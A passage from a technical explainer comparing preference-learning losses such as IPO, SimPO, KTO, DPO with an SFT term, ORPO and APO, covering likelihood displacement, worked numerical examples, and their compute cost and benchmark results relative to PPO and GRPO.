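| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No finite value | 5.0 |

A finite target limits how far a single flipped label can eventually move the policy. But the gradient of a squared loss grows with a pair's distance from its target, whereas DPO's weight on each pair is bounded, so a flipped pair can have a larger effect during training than it would under DPO.

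*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can also reach zero loss while the policy still ranks the pair the wrong way. In the running example, the reference model favours the rejected response by 19. IPO's loss reaches zero when training shifts this margin by the target of 5 towards the chosen response, which leaves the policy favouring the rejected response by 14.

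IPO makes weaker assumptions than DPO but hasn't produced better results. Zhao and colleagues tuned the settings for both losses and found that DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with those of a baseline.

### SimPO: no reference model

SimPO drops the reference model and scores each response by its average log-likelihood, as RRHF does. Its loss is

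loss = −log σ( (β / |y_w|) · log π(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) · log π(y_l | x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a target margin. SimPO's β only scales the scores and no longer sets the strength of a KL penalty.

In the running example, the average log-likelihoods are −1.0 and −1.2. With illustrative values of 2 for β and 0.5 for γ, the expression inside the sigmoid is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The loss is 0.74 and the weight is 0.52, so SimPO gives this pair somewhat more weight than DPO does, although the averages are already in the right order.

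Dropping the reference model saves memory and computation, but the loss no longer follows from the RLHF objective. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the margin γ stands in for the missing model. DPO subtracts the reference model's preference from each pair's score, while SimPO subtracts the same constant from every pair, as if an imaginary reference model favoured every chosen response by the same amount per token. In support, they report that when they added a margin to ordinary DPO, performance fell steadily as the margin increased. A margin therefore seems to help only when no reference model is present.

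### KTO: one response at a time

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, doesn't need pairs. Each training example contains a prompt, one response and a label that marks the response as desirable or undesirable, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user. Writing h for the response's log-ratio, log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), the loss is

desirable response: λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β · (h − z) ) ]

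undesirable response: λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β · (z − h) ) ]

The baseline z estimates the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. KTO computes z from other responses in the training batch and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The loss falls as the implicit reward of a desirable response rises relative to the baseline, or as that of an undesirable response falls. The weights λ_D and λ_U let developers compensate for having many more examples of one kind. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses from a reference point.

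With β at 0.1, z at 1 and both weights at 1, the chosen response from the example has a loss of 0.475 if a user marks it desirable, and the rejected response has a loss of 0.450 if a user marks it undesirable.

Unlike DPO, KTO gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict what the policy has learned. Its gradient is proportional to σ(v) · σ(−v), where v is the input to the sigmoid in its loss. This product is 0.25 at the baseline, where v is 0, and falls to 0.05 when v is −3, where DPO's weight would be 0.95. Wrong labels that strongly contradict the policy therefore have little effect, but the same is true of correct labels on responses where the policy is badly wrong.

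### One form for DPO, IPO and SLiC

DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC differ only in the function that they apply to the implicit reward margin. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, use this common form, which Tang and colleagues introduced as generalised preference optimisation:

loss = average of f(m) over the preference pairs

The slope of f determines how hard each pair pulls. A negative pull in this table means that training narrows the margin.

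| Method | f(m) | Pull at m = −3 | Pull at m = 0.3 | Pull at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (m − 1/2)² | 7 | 0.4 | −5 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When τ equals β, this version of IPO is the earlier formula multiplied by β², which leaves the target unchanged. The sizes of the pulls can't be compared directly across methods, because a developer can rescale a loss through the learning rate. The methods differ in how the pull changes with the margin. As a pair becomes more badly misranked, the pull levels off in DPO and SLiC but keeps growing in IPO.

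The SLiC row differs from SLiC-HF, which has no reference model and adds a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term. Measuring likelihoods relative to a reference model changes the example pair's hinge loss from 17 to 0.7. SimPO and KTO also don't fit the common form.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with each of these losses. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, the starting model won 13.5% of comparisons. SLiC-HF reached 15.1%, KTO 17.4%, IPO 20.4%, DPO 25.1% and SimPO 25.9%. KTO was designed for unpaired data, so training on a paired dataset doesn't show its main advantage.

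### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimal policy if several conditions hold. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward function. The set of available policies must include π*, which Rafailov and colleagues' proof ensures by allowing any distribution over responses, not just those a particular network can produce. The reference model must give every response a probability above zero, as ordinary language models do. The data must also contain enough comparisons, with labels in both directions at the rates people would actually give them.

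Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse that ideal case in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. If a share p of people prefer the first response, the average logistic loss is lowest when the margin is log(p / (1 − p)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, this equals the difference between the two rewards. DPO's margin is then finite and matches that of the RLHF-optimal policy.

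This result doesn't hold when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 73% of people prefer response A to B, and 73% prefer B to C. Under the model, each preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1, so A should lead C by 2 and win 88% of the time. If A wins only 73%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though the majority preferences consistently rank A first and C last. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model can't remove this error. The error also affects standard RLHF, since an ordinary reward model gives each response a single score too.

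A more specific problem for DPO is that the policy network may be unable to represent π*. In that case, the rewards implied by its log-ratios can't match the rewards behind the labels. Wills and colleagues cite work by Gopalan and colleagues on this case. RLHF can first fit its reward model with a network that doesn't also have to generate text, so the policy's limits matter only when RLHF trains the policy.

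### A proposed condition on the reference model

Yang and colleagues argue for a further condition. They start from a consequence of the formula for π*. For any pair,

log-likelihood gap under π* = gap under the reference model + reward difference / β

In the running example, the reference gap is −19 and β is 0.1, so the reward difference must exceed 1.9 before the RLHF-optimal policy π* gives the chosen response more probability than the rejected one. If the reward difference is 1, the gap under π* is −19 + 1/0.1 = −9. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if π* gives the chosen response more probability in every pair.

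Their counterexample starts from π* for a pair that violates the condition and shifts some probability from the rejected response to the chosen one, which lowers the DPO loss. With a reward difference of 1, moving the gap from −9 to 1 raises the margin from 1 to 2 and lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.13. They conclude that π* doesn't minimise the DPO loss, so DPO must have a different objective.

The calculation is correct for a pair whose label always points the same way, but it does not depend on the condition being violated. At π* the margin equals the reward difference whatever the reference gap is, so the same shift also lowers the one-sided loss for pairs that satisfy the condition. The result reverses when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. With a reward difference of 1, 27% of labels favour the lower-reward response. The loss averaged over labels in both directions then rises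 from 0.58 at a margin of 1 to 0.66 at a margin of 2, and π* is the minimum.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO works whichever response π* favours, and that RLHF itself favours the rejected response when their condition fails. The condition therefore identifies pairs that the shared optimum leaves in the wrong order by raw likelihood, rather than the point at which DPO and RLHF diverge.

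The one-sided labels in the counterexample are still realistic, because most preference datasets have one label per pair. With one label, no finite margin minimises DPO's loss on an isolated pair, and the same is true of an unrestricted reward model's loss. Developers can stop a reward model's training early and then apply the KL penalty to its finite scores. DPO fits the labels and sets the distance from the reference model at the same time, so its margins depend heavily on when training stops and how the network generalises.

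Training can also stall before it reaches the optimum. If the example policy raised its gap from −19 to 0, the margin would be 1.9 and the pair's weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.13. If the reference gap were −47, the weight at a gap of zero would be only 0.009. A reference model that strongly favours the rejected response can thus leave DPO with little gradient to finish reversing the order.

Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for the Llama 3 model, with β at 0.1. The reference gaps had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward difference divided by β averaged just 0.20. The mean reward difference was therefore 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry would make a typical label almost random. The reward scores were probably on a different scale, in which case the 45.5% figure is a poor estimate of how often the true condition is violated. It mostly counts pairs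 in which the chosen response has the lower summed log-likelihood, perhaps often because that response is longer.

They also tested DPO with deliberately bad reference models, made by fine-tuning on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, and then ran DPO on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Their own method, which adds a margin that depends on the reference model's probabilities, scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. The gap suggests that DPO performs poorly with a bad reference model, but the cause is less clear. The published margin includes the reciprocal of a whole response's probability, which for the example pair gives a value above 10^17 and would fix the weight at one. The experiment also used a newer judge than the main comparison, so DPO's earlier 25.1% can't be used to measure how much the bad references lowered its win rate.

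## What the supervised fine-tuning term does

A contrastive loss depends on the gap between two responses, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, if the rejected response loses likelihood faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. An SFT term counters it by adding a loss that depends on the chosen response alone. SLiC-HF and RRHF had such a term from the start, but the original DPO loss has none.

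### How the loss can fall

Take the pair from the DPO example, with β at 0.1 and reference log-likelihoods of −42 for the chosen response and −23 for the rejected one. Suppose further training moves the policy like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the chosen response | −40 | −45 |
| Log-likelihood of the rejected response | −24 | −40 |
| Implicit reward margin | 0.3 | 1.4 |
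| DPO loss | 0.55 | 0.22 |

The loss has more than halved, yet the chosen response is about 150 times less likely than before and 20 times less likely than under the reference model. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that driving the rejected response's probability to zero is enough to minimise the DPO loss, whatever probability the chosen response has.

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so other responses gain whatever probability these two lose. That amount is negligible because both were already so improbable. The drop still matters because all responses share the network's weights, so an update that makes one polite refusal less likely tends to make others less likely too.

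Displacement is common in ordinary DPO training. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, observed it on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 compared answers from various language models. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for four passes through the TL;DR data. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell during the first pass, 99.63% became still less likely in each of the next three.

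### Why similar responses fall together

DPO pushes the two log-likelihoods in opposite directions with equal force, but the pushes interfere with each other. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods. After one small training step on a single pair, the changes are approximately proportional to

chosen response: |g_w|² − g_w · g_l

rejected response: g_w · g_l − |g_l|²

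The dot product g_w · g_l measures how much an update that raises the log-probability of one response also raises that of the other. The gap between the two log-probabilities always grows, because the chosen response's change exceeds the rejected one's by |g_w − g_l|². But the chosen response's log-probability still falls whenever the dot product exceeds |g_w|². For example, if |g_w|² is 4, |g_l|² is 16 and the dot product is 6, the chosen response's log-probability changes by −2 and the rejected one's by −10.

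Responses with similar wording or meaning tend to have a large dot product. In one UltraFeedback pair, the chosen answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected answer is nearly identical but omits "the protagonist". Yang and colleagues found a positive dot product in 71.4% of test pairs. In those pairs, lowering the rejected response's likelihood also pushes down the chosen response's likelihood, though not always enough to outweigh the upward push.

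Razin and colleagues derived a measure with the same structure from the network's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which it predicts each token. This measure sums the vectors over each response, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. It identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other measures of similarity did not.

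The mathematics of DPO also gives reason to expect some fall. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) considers the average implicit reward of responses sampled from the reference model. This average equals −β times a KL divergence, so it is zero while the policy matches the reference model and negative once they differ. In the earlier example with three possible responses and β at 1, the average for the optimal policy is −0.33, even though RLHF aims for exactly that policy.

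When developers fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, its samples resemble those responses, so the chosen responses' average implicit reward should also fall. In a test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the TL;DR data, Rafailov and colleagues found that the chosen responses' implicit rewards declined when SFT came before DPO but stayed above zero when it didn't.

But initial SFT can't be the only cause of displacement. Other researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity or interference among many training examples and tokens, but Razin and colleagues still found it when they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers, including in models that had no initial SFT.

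### Where the probability goes

In those experiments, each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to output agreement or disagreement. The table shows how far the chosen token's probability fell during DPO training, averaged over ten runs, and which tokens became more likely.

| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
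| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when it is harmless, as when probability shifts from "Yes" to "yes". They call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse responses, such as those with the opposite meaning.

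Training a language model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make it produce "Yes". The model scores each token by multiplying its hidden embedding by that token's vector, and training moves the embedding along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. Suppose each vector were a single number for how negative the word is, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1, and moving the embedding by that amount changes the scores by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both.

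The same thing can happen with whole responses. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. If both responses in a pair are refusals, the contrast can suppress what they have in common. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented the drop more effectively than adding an SFT term did.

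Displacement does not always do visible harm. Pipano and colleagues found that after one epoch of DPO, many chosen responses had become less likely, yet GPT-4 still preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's 51.8% of the time. The win rate fell to 45.0% after two epochs and 34.7% after four, as the chosen responses kept losing likelihood. Overfitting would produce a similar decline, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the damage displacement caused.

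### Adding the term to DPO

Pang and colleagues, who worked on reasoning tasks, were among several groups that added an SFT term to DPO in 2024. Researchers often call the result DPO+NLL, because the SFT loss is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response:

loss = −log σ(m) − α · log π(y_w | x)

The weight α sets the strength of the SFT term. The gradient now pushes the chosen log-likelihood up with strength β · σ(−m) + α and still pushes the rejected one down with strength β · σ(−m). In the example with gradient values of 4, 16 and 6, the chosen log-likelihood rises when the upward push is more than 1.5 times as strong as the downward push. At the start of training, with β at 0.1, any α above 0.025 is enough.

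The SFT term can also make the rejected response more likely. An SFT step changes the chosen log-likelihood in proportion to |g_w|² and the rejected one in proportion to g_w · g_l. Displacement occurs when g_w · g_l is larger than |g_w|², so in exactly those pairs, SFT on the chosen response raises the rejected log-likelihood more than the chosen one, and the contrastive part has to undo this. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) saw a milder effect in *ORPO*, where fine-tuning a small model on only the chosen responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data also made the rejected responses more likely.

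With α fixed, the SFT term also becomes stronger relative to the DPO term during training, because DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows. The next table assumes β = 0.1, α = 1 and a 40-token chosen response. It includes the common variant that averages the SFT loss over tokens, which divides the SFT gradient by 40.

| Margin | DPO's push | SFT push, summed over tokens | SFT push, averaged over tokens |
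|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 1.4 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.025 |

With a summed loss, the SFT term is 20 times as strong as DPO's push at the start and about 200 times as strong at a margin of 3. With an averaged loss, it starts half as strong as DPO's push and becomes stronger at a margin of about 1.1. The same α can therefore have very different effects in two implementations.

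Cho and colleagues argue that an α large enough to correct DPO lets the SFT term dominate, which pulls the policy away from the reference model and encourages overfitting. They calculated the loss for an example in which the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected response 0.1. An α of 0.01 or 0.1 made little difference, an α of 1 worked as intended, and an α of 10 favoured policies far from the reference model.

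They also trained a model with half a billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. DPO alone made both the chosen and rejected responses less likely. With an SFT term, the chosen responses' probability approached 100%, and the policy again moved far from the reference model. Almost any method would overfit after so many passes over so little data, but the experiment confirms that the SFT term can reverse displacement without keeping the policy close to the reference model.

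The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term changed benchmark scores only slightly. On IFEval, a test of 541 instructions, adding the term raised the half-billion-parameter model's score from 25.25 to 25.95 and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 72.73 to 73.53. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered the smaller model's score from 27.45 to 26.91. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so differences this small could be chance. In the earlier PRO experiments, the SFT term raised the reward on the human pairs by about two points.

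Keeping the chosen responses likely doesn't protect the model's other abilities either. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers about financial filings, using length-normalised DPO and an SFT term weighted at 0.5. Across eight runs, the chosen responses' implicit reward stayed close to zero, and at least 96% of the margin came from suppressing the rejected responses.

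The model's accuracy at extracting details from filings barely changed, and its accuracy at writing structured tool calls fell by 3.5 points. On a third task, which required a one-label answer, accuracy dropped from 93.75% to 63.59%. The training pairs included no examples of that task, and most of them favoured long analytical answers. Either the contrastive loss or the SFT term could have pushed the model away from short labels. Yuan did not test this by training a version without the SFT term.

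### ORPO and CPO

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) makes SFT the main part of the loss and adds a weak contrast. It needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT stage. Hong and colleagues take the average log-likelihood per token and turn it back into a probability P, then compute the odds, P / (1 − P). The loss is

loss = SFT loss − λ · log σ( log [ odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ] )

In the running example, the average log-likelihoods are −1.0 for the chosen response and −1.2 for the rejected one, so P is 0.37 and 0.30. The odds are 0.58 and 0.43, which give a contrastive loss of 0.55. Hong and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. With that value, the contrastive loss adds 0.055 to the total, while the SFT loss, averaged over tokens, adds 1.0.

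The gradients show a similar imbalance. The contrastive term raises the chosen response's average log-likelihood with a gradient of magnitude 0.067 and lowers the rejected one's with 0.061, while the SFT term raises the chosen response's with a gradient of magnitude 1. Each contrastive gradient also contains a factor of 1 / (1 − P), which grows as a response becomes more probable, from 1.4 when P is 0.3 to 10 when P is 0.9. ORPO therefore penalises a rejected response most heavily when the policy is likely to generate it.

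Hong and colleagues reported large gains for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. On the first version of AlpacaEval, it won 71.80% of comparisons after ORPO, compared with 48.37% after SFT and 50.63% after SFT followed by DPO. The DPO baseline may have been weak, since in the same set-up Llama 2's outputs could not be evaluated after SFT, with or without DPO. In Cho and colleagues' later test on the half-billion-parameter model, ORPO scored 25.81 on IFEval, about half a point above DPO and slightly below DPO with an SFT term.

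Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which Xu and colleagues introduced for machine translation in 2024, applies the logistic loss to raw log-likelihoods and adds SFT at full weight:

loss = −log σ( β · log π(y_w | x) − β · log π(y_l | x) ) − log π(y_w | x)

This is DPO+NLL with α set to 1 and no reference model. For the running pair, the expression inside the sigmoid is 0.1 × (−40 + 24) = −1.6, which gives a weight of 0.83. This is about twice the weight under DPO, mostly because the chosen response is longer. The contrastive term pushes on each response with a strength of only 0.083, so if developers sum the SFT loss over tokens, the SFT loss supplies more than 90% of the upward push on the chosen response.

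### When the chosen response is poor

The SFT term gives every chosen response the same weight, whether it is excellent or only slightly better than a terrible alternative. When a pair's label is flipped, the term makes the worse response more likely, and this effect doesn't fade once the policy has learned the wrong preference. A low-quality pair can do harm even when its label is correct. If the better of two answers contains a factual error, the contrastive loss trains the policy to prefer that answer to a worse one, but the SFT term trains the policy to write it. This may be why RRHF training on the Helpful and Harmless pairs alone lowered Alpaca's average reward.

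*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that whether to raise the likelihood of the chosen responses depends on the model being trained. Suppose the chosen responses typically score 8 out of 10 for quality and the rejected ones 6. Raising the likelihood of the chosen responses should help a model whose answers usually score 5, but it could harm one whose answers already score 9. This matters in practice because models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback.

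They propose two losses, in which r is DPO's implicit reward:

APO-zero: −σ( r(y_w) ) + σ( r(y_l) )

APO-down: σ( r(y_w) ) − σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) )

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits chosen responses that are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers both, and lowers the rejected response further. At the start of training, its upward and downward pushes on the chosen response cancel. Once the rejected response falls, the downward push becomes stronger, and the chosen response would settle about half as far down as the rejected one if the two could move independently. Likelihood displacement is therefore the intended result when the chosen responses are worse than what the model already writes.

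D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested these losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. In two, GPT-4-level judges picked the better of two responses, which came from Llama itself in the first and from other, mostly weaker models in the second. The third, CLAIR, paired Llama's answer with a light revision by GPT-4-turbo and treated the revision as the chosen response. The fourth paired Llama's answer with one that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch. The table gives the change in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over checkpoints from 18 epochs.

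| Source of the chosen responses | SFT only | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other, mostly weaker models | 0.42 | 2.85 | 1.26 | 3.52 |
| Llama itself | 2.55 | 2.71 | 2.19 | 3.06 |
| GPT-4-turbo's revisions | 0.92 | 2.77 | 4.39 | −3.61 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answers | 2.73 | −4.40 | −12.02 | 0.16 |

APO-down did best when the chosen responses came from weaker models, and APO-zero did best on the revisions. Both results fit the argument well. With Llama's own responses, the losses performed similarly, as expected when the chosen responses are only slightly better than the model's average.

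GPT-4-turbo's own answers should have been ideal chosen responses for APO-zero, but it lost 12 points on them, while plain SFT gained nearly three. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant differences between the paired answers, which a contrastive loss can use to separate them. Every rejected response in that dataset came from Llama, so the contrast may also have suppressed the model's normal way of writing. Good chosen responses are therefore not enough to make a contrastive loss safe, and an SFT term may be most useful when the chosen responses are strong but differ from the rejected ones in many ways.

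The evidence that imitating weak responses is harmful is less direct. SFT on other models' responses still gained 0.42 points on this benchmark. It lost 22 points on AlpacaEval 2, but its outputs grew by more than 12,000 characters on average, which looks more like the model failing to stop than faithfully copying mediocre answers. The table also reports results for SFT alone, rather than as a small addition to a contrastive loss.

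Since datasets mix good and bad pairs, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest scoring each pair with a reward model and choosing the loss based on the score. CLHA takes a simpler approach and turns off the SFT term for some examples.

### Resisting displacement without an SFT term

The probability of the chosen response falls when the downward push on the rejected response is too strong relative to the upward push on the chosen one. An SFT term strengthens the upward push. Several newer methods instead weaken the downward push, without further training the model to copy the chosen response.

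DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor below one. With a factor of 0.5, the chosen response in the gradient example changes by 4 − 3 = +1 instead of −2, and the rejected one by 6 − 8 = −2 instead of −10. The chosen response now rises, but the gap grows by only 3 instead of 8. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off between the chosen response's likelihood and the margin is inherent in the method when the paired responses are similar.

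The experiments covered 16 settings on each of two models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. On MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversations, seven settings beat DPO for Llama 3 and three did for Qwen 2. With a constant factor of 0.95, perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Lower perplexity means the model predicts those responses better. Making the chosen responses much more likely did not by itself produce better conversations, since the MT-Bench score with the same factor was slightly lower than DPO's for Llama 3 and identical for Qwen 2.

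Cho and colleagues' Bounded DPO limits how much suppressing the rejected response can reduce the loss. In the log-ratio for that response, it replaces the policy's probability with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. An equal mixture can't fall below half the reference probability. In the example at the start of this section, the move from −40 and −24 to −45 and −40 would raise the bounded loss from 0.58 to 0.82, though it lowered the DPO loss. For a single pair, as long as training keeps reducing the loss, the chosen response also retains at least half its reference probability.

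Bounded DPO scored 27.15 and 74.28 on IFEval for the two model sizes and 29.95 on GSM8K, higher each time than both DPO and DPO with an SFT term. These results come from the same single runs as before, so the consistent ranking is stronger evidence than the size of any one gain.

Pipano and colleagues changed the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Their loss, SquaredPO, divides β for each response by the ratio of the response's policy probability to its reference probability, so the effective β rises as the response becomes less likely. With β at 0.01, a rejected response whose log-likelihood has fallen by 5 adds 0.05 to the margin in DPO and 7.4 in SquaredPO. Under SquaredPO, the pair therefore loses almost all its influence after a modest change.

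Chosen responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO. Against the starting model, SquaredPO won 50.8% of comparisons after one epoch and 51.0% after four, while DPO's win rate fell from 51.8% to 34.7%. DPO's 51.8% was the best result for either method, but the difference between the methods after one epoch was not statistically significant. The researchers used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO. So far, the experiment shows that SquaredPO protects better against overtraining, but not that it produces a better model.

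*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) instead gives each response its own weight. In DPO, the pushes on the chosen and rejected responses both depend on the margin between them. In the proposed loss, the push on each response depends only on that response's score. The two gradients still interact through the network's parameters, so the chosen response's likelihood can fall early in training before the balance changes.

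None of these methods has replaced plain DPO. Yuan cites a 2026 study by Li that compared 20 DPO variants and found that none outperformed the original after correcting for the number of comparisons.

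## Cost and results compared with reinforcement learning

Direct methods take much less compute to train than PPO, mainly because they don't generate text during training. Their results depend heavily on where the training responses come from. DPO on a fixed set of responses often performs worse than online reinforcement learning, but in recent experiments, using fresh responses from the model being trained closed most of the gap.

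### Memory and training time

The table compares the standard version of each method.

| Method | Models in memory during training | Generates responses during training? | Needs a reward model first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value, reward and reference | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Policy and reference | No | No |
| SLiC-HF | Policy | No | Direct version: no. Sample-and-rank: yes, or a ranking model |
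| RRHF | Policy | No | Yes, unless people score the responses |
| ORPO | Policy | No | No |

A model in training needs far more memory than a frozen one, because training also stores a gradient and the optimiser's running averages for every parameter. A common set-up uses about 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training and 2 bytes for a frozen one. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 128 GB and 16 GB respectively. PPO trains two of its four models, so it needs about 288 GB if all four are this size. DPO needs 144 GB, and a method without a reference model needs 128 GB. These estimates leave out the memory used for intermediate results.

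Dropping the reference model saves much less memory than dropping the value model. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) reports that training a Llama 3 model on eight GPUs used a peak of 77 GB per GPU with DPO and 69 GB with SimPO, a saving of about 10%. Developers can save a similar amount with DPO by computing the reference model's log-likelihoods in advance. The Allen Institute for AI did this for the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, its family of open models. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the developers also processed the chosen and rejected responses separately, and the two changes together left the training loss almost identical.

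The differences in training time are larger. In one comparison, the Tulu 3 developers needed about 28 hours on two machines for PPO and about 4 hours on one machine for DPO, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), three passes through the training data took 11.0 hours with SFT and 32.6 hours with DPO on a single GPU, and about 80 hours with GRPO on two to four GPUs. GRPO therefore used roughly five to ten times as many GPU-hours as DPO. DPO is slower than SFT partly because it processes two responses to each prompt.

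These figures cover training alone. If developers build their preference pairs by generating and scoring new responses, they still need a reward model or judge model, as in RRHF and the sample-and-rank version of SLiC-HF. For most of the Tulu 3 pairs, the developers collected four responses to each prompt from different models, and GPT-4o rated each response on four aspects of quality. This work is expensive, but it happens outside the training loop, so developers can process all the prompts in parallel and reuse the scored responses in many training runs. PPO has to generate new responses in every run.

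### Comparisons with PPO

The main evidence from 2024 favoured PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, DPO reached a reward of 0.611 on the Helpful and Harmless data, compared with 0.718 for PPO. When GPT-4 compared their answers, PPO won 42% of the time, DPO won 30% and the rest were ties. PPO also scored slightly higher on several benchmarks in earlier work on the Tulu models, as Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*.

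The gap was much wider in programming. On CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO training on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none and often wrote meaningless code fragments.

The researchers argue that DPO can shift probability to responses that the preference data doesn't cover. Suppose only three responses exist, and the data contains a single pair in which A beats B. Driving B's probability to zero is enough to minimise the DPO loss, so a policy that produces A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time fits the data as well as one that always produces A. RLHF applies its KL penalty to whatever the policy generates, so it penalises a move to C if C is unlikely under the reference model. In a toy experiment with eight possible responses,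 DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23.

PPO needed careful tuning to get these results. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, the SFT model solved 38.6%. A basic version of PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using much larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy together raised it to 44.4%. From the basic version alone, PPO would have appeared to make the model worse. Any comparison with a lightly tuned RLHF baseline, including the one in the CLHA experiments, may therefore understate how well RLHF can perform.

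Later studies were less favourable to PPO. Tulu 3 compared it with DPO on the same prompts and preference data and found that PPO's average scores were similar but slightly lower. The reward model was trained only once and not tuned, so PPO may have had room to improve.

Spangher and colleagues tested 17 methods on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, in more than 3,500 training runs. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model then compared each method's outputs with those of the SFT model:

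| Method | Win rate on TL;DR | Win rate on Helpful and Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

They tried several learning rates, KL weights and sampling temperatures for PPO, but they did not vary the batch size, which had mattered most in the 2024 study. Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so although the results suggest that DPO's loss can compete with reinforcement learning, they don't show that a fixed dataset is enough.

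### Fixed data or fresh responses

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO and varied how often they copied the latest weights into the model that generated the responses. In the offline version, every response came from the starting model, while in the online version they copied the weights after every update. For math problems, they used a program to check the answers and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. For chat prompts, they scored the responses with a reward model and paired the best with the worst.

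| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
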